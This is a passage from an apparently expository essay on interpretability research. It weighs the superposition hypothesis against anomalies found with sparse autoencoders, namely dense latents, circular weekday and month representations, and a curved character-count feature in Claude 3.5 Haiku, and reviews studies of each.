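| Days and months on circles | One latent per feature | One-dimensionality | Perhaps nothing, if each day is a separate feature |
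| Error that wider dictionaries do not remove | The error shrinks towards zero | Linearity | Any of the other four assumptions |
| Counts that depend on dictionary width | The number of latents settles | Identifiability | One-dimensionality, or the core |

The remaining error is the least informative of the four anomalies because it contains everything an SAE cannot build from a few directions, whether nonlinear, dense or spread across layers. Circles are ambiguous because, as Shi and colleagues note, correlated one-dimensional features can also form a circle when the layer squeezes them together. Changing counts could come from the training objective or from curved features, which an SAE can only cut into pieces. No anomaly is specific evidence against the single-layer assumption, so attributing an anomaly to it requires separate evidence.

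Of the four anomalies, only the changing feature counts threaten the hard core directly. If there is no fact about how many features a layer represents, it makes no sense to say that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

### The undefined feature

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature". The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. They objected that this misses what seems special about features such as "cat" and "car", because it also counts the sum of the two, which looks like a mixture. The second defines a feature as a property that people can understand. This would exclude anything unfamiliar, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model discovered before chemists did. The third, their working definition, is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

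They declined to settle on any of these, warning against getting attached to a definition too early. A footnote cites "a famous book by Lakatos" in support. The book is *Proofs and Refutations*, in which an imaginary class discusses the theorem that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equals 2. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Some pupils respond by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube, while others work out which step of the proof it breaks and arrive at a better theorem. The book therefore supports keeping definitions open during research, but it equally illustrates the danger of changing a definition to protect a claim from every counterexample.

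If "feature" can mean anything, the core is trivially true. A layer with one dimension might have an activation between 0 and 1. A decoder can read nine properties from it, "above 0.1", "above 0.2" and so on up to "above 0.9", so on the broadest definition even an untrained network has more features than dimensions. Requiring linearity does not solve the problem, since Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. For example, their nonlinear code stores x and y in a single number t. If the first feature is x rounded down to one decimal place, instead of x itself, then t is that feature plus a tenth of y, which is a linear sum.

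Familiar properties cause the same trouble. Elhage and colleagues discuss an example from neuroscience with sixteen items, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. Four on-off neurons are enough to give every item its own pattern. The four dimensions hold sixteen features if each item is a feature, but only four if the features are the yes-or-no distinctions the neurons encode. The example weakens the paper's argument that crowding occurs because language models presumably contain information about more people than they have neurons. Thirty yes-or-no attributes, each with its own dimension, can distinguish more than a billion people. Containing information about many people therefore shows crowding only if being about a particular person is a feature in its own right.

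The third definition offers some protection, because it makes what counts as a feature depend on what larger networks do. If a larger network devotes a neuron to each person, then each person is a feature. But according to a footnote in the paper, even arbitrarily large networks may keep many of their features in superposition. The definition helps with curve detectors, which researchers find as single neurons in many image models, but it helps little with the disputed features, which are known only from superposition.

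Barez and colleagues have a newer and broader definition of a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the network expresses it. Circles therefore no longer conflict with the definition of a feature, although they still conflict with the one-dimensional format of an SAE's latents. The causal requirement rules out many arbitrary functions, but it doesn't determine how many features there are, since Barez and colleagues accept that a network may represent one concept through several structures.

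The core still has content, because once someone fixes a list of features, it is either true or false of a given layer. In the toy experiment, where the researchers wrote the list, it was true of networks with a ReLU on sparse data and false of networks without one. The core also requires less precision than the joint prediction that the number of latents will settle at the number of features. Confirming the core in a layer of 512 neurons takes only 513 features that meet an agreed standard, however many borderline cases there are beyond those. The joint prediction depends on the total number of features, so borderline cases affect it.

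Work on the board game Othello shows that changing what counts as a feature can be productive. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes it in another comment on Elhage and colleagues. Researchers had trained a language model to predict moves, and a small nonlinear network could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Editing the represented board changed the model's moves, which suggested that the model used this information, but linear readings failed. This looked like strong evidence against linearity. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the toy-model paper, replied that the model might be using different features. Nanda had independently reached the same idea, and found that a linear reading succeeds if each square is described as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white. The model predicts moves for both sides, so the colour of "my" pieces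 changes every turn. Editing the activations along the new directions led the model to play moves that were legal on the altered board.

Olah's reply had content because it implied that a linear reading of the board existed. The evidence at the time seemed to rule this out, and Nanda could look for such a reading. If none had been found, the reply would have resembled the superthread, since one can always suppose that the right features are different ones.

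## Dense latents and the assumption of sparsity

In an SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of which are active on each token, the average latent is active on 0.4 per cent of tokens. Some are active far more often, and researchers usually call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Typical dense latents are active on 10 to 50 per cent, but in the most extreme case in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a dictionary for the language model Pythia, about a tenth of the latents are active on more than 90 per cent.

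The joint prediction rules out dense latents. They are also hard to interpret, because few short descriptions fit a third of all text. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson recall that researchers often assumed dense activity was noise. If those researchers were right, the identifiability assumption is wrong, and better training should remove dense latents. If the network itself has dense features, the sparsity assumption is wrong.

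### Penalising dense latents

A penalty on the number of active latents controls only their average frequency. The expected number of active latents per token is the sum of the latents' individual frequencies, so one latent active on 40 per cent of tokens adds as much to the penalty as forty latents active on 1 per cent each. Training will keep the dense latent if it reduces the reconstruction error more than the forty would. A top-k SAE also fixes only the total number of active latents per token, so it doesn't limit how often any one latent is active.

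Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Callum McDougall and Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind tried to close this gap in 2025. They describe the attempt in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, part of a longer post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. (A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold.) They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, so that latent i costs

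fᵢ + fᵢ²/f₀

where the researcher chooses f₀. With f₀ at 10 per cent, the latent active on 40 per cent of tokens costs 2, while the forty rarer latents together cost 0.44.

The team trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B language model. The new penalty largely eliminated the dense latents and barely changed the frequencies of the others. Reconstruction became slightly worse for a given number of active latents, but still compared well with that of top-k SAEs.

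To find out whether the new dictionaries were easier to interpret, the team tested how accurately written descriptions predicted each latent's activity. A plain average over latents can mislead, because a dictionary could score well by having thousands of latents for particular word pairs, even if a few hundred dense latents did all the reconstruction. The team therefore weighted each latent's score by how often it was active. On this measure, dictionaries trained with the penalty tended to score higher than the standard JumpReLU SAE, although another design scored best when few latents were active.

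These results do not establish that the dense latents were artefacts. As Smith and colleagues point out, the penalty may break each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, which would also lower the frequencies with little loss in reconstruction quality. A commenter objected that the penalty was ad hoc, and that dense latents might span a subspace the network uses. Splitting them could then improve the dictionary's scores while making it a worse match for the network's own features. The researchers agreed that this was plausible. One of them replied that ad hoc training methods are acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what one cares about, but the commenter doubted that these scores did.

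That reply is reasonable for an engineering tool, which can be useful whatever the network's features are like, but it does not support the claim that all the network's features are sparse.

### Removing the subspace instead

Chen and Batson looked at the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million and found plausible interpretations for six. Many concerned grammar or the division of text into tokens, such as those for commas and line breaks. This surprised them, because a dictionary that large had ample room to split dense features into sparser ones. The dictionary came from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the outputs of a network's layers from their inputs.

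Plausible interpretations of ten features are weak evidence about where dense latents come from. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested their origin by intervening on layer 25, the last layer, of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a top-k SAE, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training produces dense latents regardless of the data, they should reappear in the new SAE. As a control, they also removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE. They ran the comparison with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

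At both widths, removing the dense subspace left far fewer dense latents than either the original SAE or the control had. The paper's introduction says "virtually no" dense latents came back, which is stronger than the wording in the section on the experiment. Longer training did not remove dense latents, and their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

The experiment makes it hard to dismiss dense latents as noise from training, since they depend on something in the activations. But it doesn't show that each dense latent is a feature. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper that preceded the study, reports that SAEs with different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Sun and colleagues accept that their dense latents may be mixtures of the network's own dense features. When two features are nearly always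 active, training an SAE does little to favour their exact directions over another pair that spans the same plane.

A later paper, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), examines a different group of latents, in models where a few unusually large values make a single direction account for most of the variance in the activations, up to 99.9 per cent. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one latent, or with any of infinitely many pairs that tilt to opposite sides of it, so that their sideways components cancel. A top-k SAE is not penalised for using a pair as long as it stays within its limit on active latents. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no match in an SAE trained from another random start.

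Removing the dominant direction before training made most of the top 50 latents reproducible in every affected model. The unstable latents therefore depended on a real direction, but the particular latents were an accident of training. The same could be true of some dense latents, and the experiment on layer 25 could not show whether it was. The parallel is only partial, because Delisle and Tan selected latents by importance rather than frequency, and in Llama models those latents were active almost only on the first token. The two Gemma 2 models were also the least affected of the ten they tested.

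### Why dense latents come in pairs

Sun and colleagues found that many dense latents have a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the similarity of the encoder directions by the similarity of the decoder directions. Each latent's score was its highest product with any other latent. Opposite latents have similarities near −1, so their product is near 1. Near-duplicates would also score near 1, but the team found none. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and in both top-k and JumpReLU SAEs.

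The explanation lies in a restriction on SAEs. Most designs do not allow a latent's value to be negative. Suppose the network stores a signed quantity y along a direction d, so that it contributes y times d to the activation. An SAE can split this into two latents with directions d and −d:

z₁ = ReLU(y),  z₂ = ReLU(−y),  yd = z₁d + z₂(−d)

Only one of them is active at a time. If y is positive as often as it is negative, each is active on about half of all tokens.

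Strictly, a single latent could represent the quantity, because an SAE also adds a constant offset to every reconstruction. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) worked out when two latents are better, for SAEs that penalise the sum of the latents' values. Suppose the quantity is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on five tokens. With the offset at 0, one latent is enough, but it is active on four tokens and its values add up to 10. With the offset at 2, the SAE needs two opposite latents, but each is active on only two tokens and their values add up to 6. If the quantity is instead 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4, an offset at 0 gives the smallest sum, so one latent is enough.

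In general, the offset with the smallest penalty is the median. A quantity that sits at its minimum on more than half of all tokens therefore gets one latent, and a denser quantity gets an opposite pair, with neither latent active more than half the time. This fits the usual ceiling of 50 per cent. But the SAEs that Sun and colleagues studied limit the number of active latents, not the sum of their values, so the proof does not strictly cover them. Such a limit penalises a nearly always active latent less, which may explain why the Pythia dictionary has so many of them.

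If the ban on negative values causes the pairs, lifting it should merge each pair into one latent. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE that allows negative values for this reason, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that splitting by sign doubles the number of latents used for each two-sided direction. Dorrell states that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative values and credits Sun and colleagues with the finding, but their paper describes experiments only with SAEs that forbid them.

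Pairs of opposite latents strengthen the conflict with the assumption of sparsity, because two latents that are each active on 40 per cent of tokens may represent a single quantity that is present on 80 per cent.

### What dense latents do

Sun and colleagues next tried to work out what the dense latents represent. They used published JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, and sorted the dense latents into six classes.

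| Class | What the latents track | Cut-off for membership | Where the class appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10; text throughout |
| Context-binding | A topic that differs from text to text | Over 75 per cent of changes under steering go the expected way | Middle layers |
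| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies in the ten weakest output directions | 40 per cent of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or most suppressed share it | 20 per cent of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Prediction score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | Early layers |
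| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Similarity above 0.75 | One opposite pair, found consistently |

The team chose these cut-offs as reasonable values for a chart and does not treat them as natural boundaries. Some of the classes make sense as dense features. Every token has a position in its sentence, for instance, and a model that has to predict full stops can always use that information. The latents that track paragraphs did not respond to line breaks the researchers inserted for formatting, which suggests that these latents follow real paragraph breaks.

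Most of this evidence is correlational, but the team tested some nullspace latents by intervention. The last step of a language model turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token, and it nearly ignores certain directions. The network can still use these directions because it rescales the whole activation to a standard size before this step. If the part that affects the scores has length 3 and the ignored part, at right angles to it, has length 4, the total length is 5, so rescaling to length 1 leaves the useful part at 0.6. Without the ignored part, it would be 1. A large ignored part therefore shrinks the differences between the scores and makes the prediction less certain, which raises its entropy, the usual measure of this uncertainty.

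The researchers held the activation constant along each nullspace latent's direction and compared the change in entropy with the change for 50 randomly chosen latents. Some nullspace latents had much larger effects than the random ones. One had by far the largest effect, and fixing its direction lowered the entropy. When the researchers also froze the rescaling factor, this effect shrank substantially, as expected if the model uses the direction to control its confidence. This is the study's best evidence that a dense latent tracks something the network uses. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so being a nullspace latent does not show that a latent has a function.

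The six classes together account for less than half of the dense latents, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their evidence therefore supports the view that some dense latents reflect dense features, but their title is more general.

### Do dense features count against superposition?

Dense features contradict the sparsity assumption but not the hard core, because a layer can represent them in dimensions of their own, as in the toy experiment, while the other features share the rest. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, 21 alphabet latents make up a fifth of the dense latents, so there are about 105 dense latents in all. Giving each its own dimension would use less than 5 per cent of the 2,304 available, and each opposite pair needs only one.

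Compatibility is a weak result, since a theory can be compatible with an observation that it does nothing to explain. But superposition also implies something about how dense features should be arranged. Suppose two features have arrows of length 1 with overlap c, and the second feature is active on a share p of tokens with strength s. A reading along the first arrow is then wrong by cs whenever the second feature is active, which gives an average squared error of

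c²ps²

For the same overlap and strength, a feature active on half of all tokens causes 100 times as much squared error as one active on 0.5 per cent. Its overlap must be ten times smaller for it to cause no more error than the rarer feature. A ReLU helps less than it does with sparse features, because a signed quantity raises other features' readings about half the time, whichever direction represents it. So, other things being equal, features that are active more often should have directions that overlap less with the others.

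Neither Sun and colleagues nor Anthropic directly tested whether dense directions overlap less with sparse ones than sparse directions do with one another. Sun and colleagues did compare the directions of latents, but to find opposite pairs. The nearest measurement is in Anthropic's update, where three dense features in early layers, for content words, line breaks and commas, had similarities of about 0.5. This appears to count against lower overlap, but the directions describe what a transcoder feature adds to later layers, not how a layer stores the feature. Anthropic also found no opposite pairs among these features and warned that transcoders and SAEs can have different geometries.

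A test on SAE latents would have its own problem, because Dorrell shows that SAE training restricts how latents can overlap. For example, two latents that are never inactive at the same time cannot keep strongly overlapping directions, because merging them would lower the training penalty. Small overlaps between dense latents could therefore result from SAE training. A convincing test would need directions found another way, for instance by training a linear classifier to predict a known property such as position in the sentence.

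### Directions that change their meaning

Context-binding latents raise a more serious difficulty than density does. In the simple account, a feature's direction means the same thing in every text. Sun and colleagues describe an opposite pair of latents in layer 12. In one text, one latent followed facts about a casino and the other followed a search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents followed healthcare and a press conference.

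To see whether the model uses these directions, the team gave it at least 400 tokens of text and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair was active. They let the model continue the text normally, then again while pushing its activations towards one latent or the other. Another language model judged which set of phrases each continuation resembled. For one pair in layer 13, when the push changed the verdict, the change was in the expected direction 81.5 per cent of the time. When the judge instead compared the continuations with phrases from other texts, it usually could not decide. For the pairs with the highest success rates, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5 per cent to 53–80 per cent.

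One explanation is that each direction works like a register, a slot that holds whichever topic is current. The model could then represent many topics with few dimensions by reusing a direction for different topics in different texts, instead of adding overlapping contributions at the same time, as in superposition. The rest of the activation would have to indicate which topic the slot currently holds.

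The direction might also have one fixed but abstract meaning, such as "the topic introduced first", and Sun and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Redescribing the features worked for the Othello board, where the new description led to a reading that Neel Nanda could test. To test an abstract meaning here, someone would have to state it in advance and use it to predict which latent will be active in new texts. The descriptions that a language model produced from several texts at once, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", were too vague for that.

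A third possible explanation is ordinary interference. If a latent's direction overlaps slightly with those of many sparse features, its apparent topic will depend on which of them are active in a given text. This would fit the suspicion that some dense latents are mixtures, and it would not count against superposition. The steering results do not distinguish between the three explanations.

### The five appraisal questions

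The two responses to dense latents revise different assumptions, so they should be judged separately. Accepting dense features has the better record, mainly because the toy experiment had described them before dense latents appeared in SAEs. However, that response's one confirmed prediction does not favour superposition in particular, because any theory on which activations contain dense signals would also predict the result of removing the subspace. The prediction about overlap is more distinctive, because a theory in which every feature has its own dimension gives no reason for overlap to vary with frequency.

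| Question | Penalising dense latents | Accepting dense features |
|---|---|---|
| Failed prediction and assumption | Each latent is active on few inputs; the revision blames identifiability | The same prediction; the revision blames sparsity |
| Revision, and whether available beforehand | An extra training penalty on frequent activity; no, researchers devised it in response to dense latents | Some features are dense and share their dimensions little or not at all; yes, in the toy experiment of 2022 |
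| New prediction | Dense latents can go at little cost, leaving a more interpretable dictionary | Dense latents will not return once their subspace is gone; dense directions overlap less than sparse ones |
| Test and result | The cost was small and weighted scores tended to improve, but splitting dense latents could explain both | Sun and colleagues largely confirmed the first at one layer of one model; they did not test the second |
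| Same prediction from a rival | Yes, if the penalty only splits real dense features into rarer latents | Yes for the first; no for the second, if the rival gives every feature its own dimension |

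## Circular and multidimensional features

In some language models, the days of the week and the months of the year form circles in calendar order. Each circle lies in a plane, which could be a single two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features with different directions. Only the first would contradict the assumption that every feature has a single direction, so using the circles as evidence against that assumption requires a way to tell the two cases apart.

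### Features that cannot be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition. They treat a feature as a function that gives a list of numbers for every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides them into two groups, a and b, in either of these ways:

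- The groups are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The team calls such a feature separable and suggests latitude and longitude as an example.
- The feature is a mixture of two distributions that never overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. A representation that gives each breed of dog its own axis is a mixture, because every dog lies on just one axis.

A two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two independent features or into a mixture in which one part lies on a line. Points spread evenly around a circle form an irreducible feature. Their coordinates are not independent, since a point at the far right of the circle cannot also be at the top, and no straight line meets the circle in more than two places.

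Real activations are too noisy to meet exact conditions, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index measures how much knowing one coordinate reveals about the other, using the lowest value found across 1,000 rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line, where the band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line.

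Seven separate points are harder to classify than a full circle. If the days sit exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon and are equally common, a line through any two corners holds two sevenths of the points. By the strict definition, that makes them a mixture. Their mixture index is 29 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for an unbroken ring and 64 per cent for an artificial mixture that the team tested. The index therefore does little to distinguish seven separate days from a continuous circle.

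### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although each SAE latent is one-dimensional. They argued that a dictionary with only two latents for a circle would need both to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A larger dictionary should instead learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle. When they trained an SAE with ten latents on an artificial circle, the latents spread out around it and only some were active at a time. No choice of directions was more natural than another.

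Latents for the same circle should therefore have similar directions. The team grouped the latents of existing dictionaries by similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups by eye. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 groups by a combination of the two scores, the groups containing these circles came 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively.

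In Mistral 7B, the team looked at about 2,000 groups and again found circles for the days and months, but no other clear cases. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them. Some extra points fell in sensible places on Mistral's circles, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

If a circle counts as one feature, these results contradict the expectation of one latent per feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats whole manifolds (curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts) as the objects an SAE should recover.

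### Adding days by rotation

A circle is a convenient shape for calendar arithmetic. Put Monday at an angle of 0 degrees and give each later day another 51.4 degrees, a seventh of a turn. Friday is then at 205.7 degrees, where the cosine is −0.901 and the sine is −0.434. Adding three days means turning by a further 154.3 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.901 and a sine of 0.434. The standard rules for adding angles are:

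cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The first gives 0.812 + 0.188 = 1, and the second gives 0.391 − 0.391 = 0. The point (1, 0) is Monday, which is three days after Friday.

The rotation goes from Sunday back to Monday without an extra step. If the days were instead numbered along a line from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, Friday plus three would be 7, and the model would have to subtract 7 to get Monday. The calculation also needs both coordinates. Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, 0.623, but the days after them, Wednesday and Monday, have different cosines, so a model that stored only the cosine could not add one day correctly.

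Engels and colleagues tested three models on prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing, even though it has circles for both days and months.

### What patching shows

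The team used activation patching, which edits a model's activations, to test whether the two better models use their circles. They fitted a linear map from a day's activation to a point on a circle, then replaced that point with the point for another day. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts so that it could not reveal the original day. They then measured how far the edit shifted the model's output from the old answer towards the new one.

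In the early layers of both models, this edit worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day of the week. Editing the plane found in Mistral's SAE also worked. At layer 8, it put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.01 points in the model's scores, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the prompts. But the SAE's plane transferred better to neighbouring layers.

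This is good evidence that later layers use the plane to identify the day in the prompt, but it does not show that they add by rotation. A model that had memorised the answers to all 49 questions could also get the day from this plane, and the same edit would change its answer.

Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and found that the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. But later layers would produce much the same pattern if they only checked which of seven directions the point was closest to. The team also took activations from late in Mistral, subtracted the parts that the starting day and the number of days explain separately, and found that the remainder formed a circle for the answer. Several algorithms are still possible given this evidence. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock,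 use circles in at least two ways, which researchers call the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms.

More recent work gives a reason to doubt that Llama uses rotation. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reporting that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If so, the circle may help identify the day while the model does the arithmetic another way.

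### An appendix that never appeared

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues referred readers to an appendix, "What about Multidimensional Features?", for a discussion of features as manifolds. The paper does not contain that appendix, so the reference wrongly suggests that they had already dealt with the question. Chris Olah acknowledged in 2024 that the team had promised the explanation and failed to publish it.

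Researchers had considered multidimensional features before anyone found circular ones, and Bricken and colleagues speculated about feature manifolds in 2023. But the 2022 paper did not explain how its definition of a linear representation would extend to such features or what shapes they could have.

Engels and colleagues revised the hypothesis by replacing each feature's arrow with a small subspace:

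h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ is a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and V₁ holds the directions of its subspace. As before, there are far more features than dimensions, each feature is sparse, and different features' subspaces are nearly at right angles. The team calls this version stricter than the old one, because a two-dimensional feature can always be written as a sum of two one-dimensional ones. Activations can therefore still be sums of vectors, but the circles challenge the idea that each vector is a separate unit of meaning.

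The team also proved that a layer has room for exponentially many such subspaces. In their lower bound, the exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the subspaces' dimension, so the exponent for planes is a quarter of the exponent for lines. If the true capacity is close to this bound, a network that is short of room would benefit greatly from keeping each feature in as few dimensions as possible.

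### Olah's note on linearity

Olah responded to the work on circles with his own revision in July 2024, in an Anthropic note called *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* He said that the 2022 definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept only the second, which requires that contributions add up and scale with intensity.

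The new definition allows circles but restricts their geometry. Making any point on a manifold more or less intense must move it along a ray from the origin, so the whole manifold shrinks towards zero as the intensity falls. Changing the meaning must therefore change the angle. The circles in GPT-2 fit this description. Their direction of greatest variance represents intensity, which makes the full shape more like a cone. Olah was writing in response to those circles, so the fit is not a novel prediction.

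Olah thought most interpretability research could adapt easily to multidimensional features, but he wrote in the note that if representations did not add and scale in this way, "it's back to the drawing board". Modell's later definition of superposition still requires addition but relaxes the scaling requirement, allowing a concept's contribution to follow any curve.

Olah suspected that one could describe any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional ones. He suggested continuity as a reason to prefer the multidimensional description. For example, if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single continuous feature.

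### The gaps between the days

Engels and colleagues tried a similar test on Mistral 7B and found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed such shifts, but their experiments in Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the shifts mean little.

For clock times, the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers also pushed the activation halfway to the next day and asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour moved by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the plane of the circle moved it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day almost entirely outside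 the circle.

Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations in the gaps either. In prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the direction of one day or the other. As the two days became equally likely, it moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre. Olah's rule about intensity would predict this, but a separate one-dimensional feature for each day would behave the same way.

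The researchers also moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model were switching between seven states. The output changed more smoothly when they did the same at layer 28, close to the output. That may explain why an earlier study, which steered at that depth, found a continuous change. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven spokes of a wheel. They point out that days are discrete, so a concept such as colour might give a different result.

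These findings weaken the case for treating the week as an irreducible feature. Seven spokes are seven one-dimensional sets that never overlap, so they count as a mixture under the strict definition, like the breeds of dog. The extra "weekend" point in Mistral does not settle whether the week is irreducible, because it could be an eighth spoke.

### A circle made of one-dimensional features

If the days and months are separate features, their circular arrangement still needs an explanation. Lucas Prieto and colleagues offer one in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. The 2022 toy experiment mostly used features that occurred independently, which made interference harmful. But January and February often appear in the same text, so if the word "January" slightly raises the reading for "February", the error is often in the right direction.

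Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial features, each correlated most strongly with its neighbours in a ring. When the network had fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the twelve feature directions in a circle, although each feature was still one-dimensional. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, as in the 2022 experiment, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

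Arranging features in a circle also allows smaller weights. If each of the twelve arrows has a length of about 1, their squared lengths add up to about 12. A linear network that places all twelve in the plane that best captures their correlations needs a total of only 2. Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the arrangement with the smaller total.

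The team found the same effect with real text. They trained an autoencoder to store, in 1,000 dimensions, which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. The twelve months formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to December. The network barely recovered "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but did much better when related words were present.

However, this cannot explain every circle. Networks trained on modular addition form circles even when no two numbers occur together more often than any other two. Prieto and colleagues say that such networks store values, in this case sines and cosines, instead of marking which of several things is present. They also found a map of American cities in a network trained to tell which of two cities lies further north or west. Keeping only the two directions that encoded the map reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 per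 cent, while removing just those two reduced it to 22 per cent.

A circle in a language model could have either origin, but the two readings lead to different expectations.

| Test | Separate features packed into a plane | One circular feature | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the network more dimensions | The circle breaks up | The circle remains if the network calculates with it | The months' circle breaks up in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders |
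| Compare the order with how often items occur together | The orders match | The circle can form without any correlation | Uninformative for days and months, since calendar order fits both readings |
| Look for intermediate values | The gaps are empty | Intermediate values fill the gaps | For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found the gaps largely empty |
| Check how later layers use the plane | They need only tell which item is present | They calculate with the angle | The patching results fit both; Feucht and colleagues' result favours the first |

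The first test is hard to run on existing language models. GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, and Llama 3 8B, with 4,096, both have circles, but the larger model probably also represents more features. It would be better to train models of several widths on the same text. Researchers could also change the training text so that the days most often mentioned together are not neighbours in the calendar. If packing explains the circle, its order should follow the new pattern, whereas a model that uses the circle for calendar arithmetic would need to keep the days in calendar order.

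On present evidence, the packing explanation fits the weekday circle better. This is surprising because the weekday circle did more than any other example to popularise multidimensional features.

### A curve for counting characters

The best case for a multidimensional feature comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

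A linear function of the activations predicts the character count well, accounting for 98.5 per cent of its variance. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. It took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the curve's variance. A good linear fit therefore does not show that a feature is one-dimensional, since a curve can rise steadily in one direction while it bends in others.

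Interventions confirmed that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them greatly increased its prediction error when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the part of the activation that encoded one count with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

The model also appears to use the curve's geometry in its calculations. It represents the width of the text on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the two line up when the number of characters left falls within a certain range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of that number. No one has shown anything comparable for Llama's representation of weekdays.

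In the dictionary for this model, ten features cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as valid descriptions of the same thing, but say that breaking a curve into pieces imposes a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand the model. The pieces also fit the curve imperfectly, so curvature may be one source of reconstruction error.

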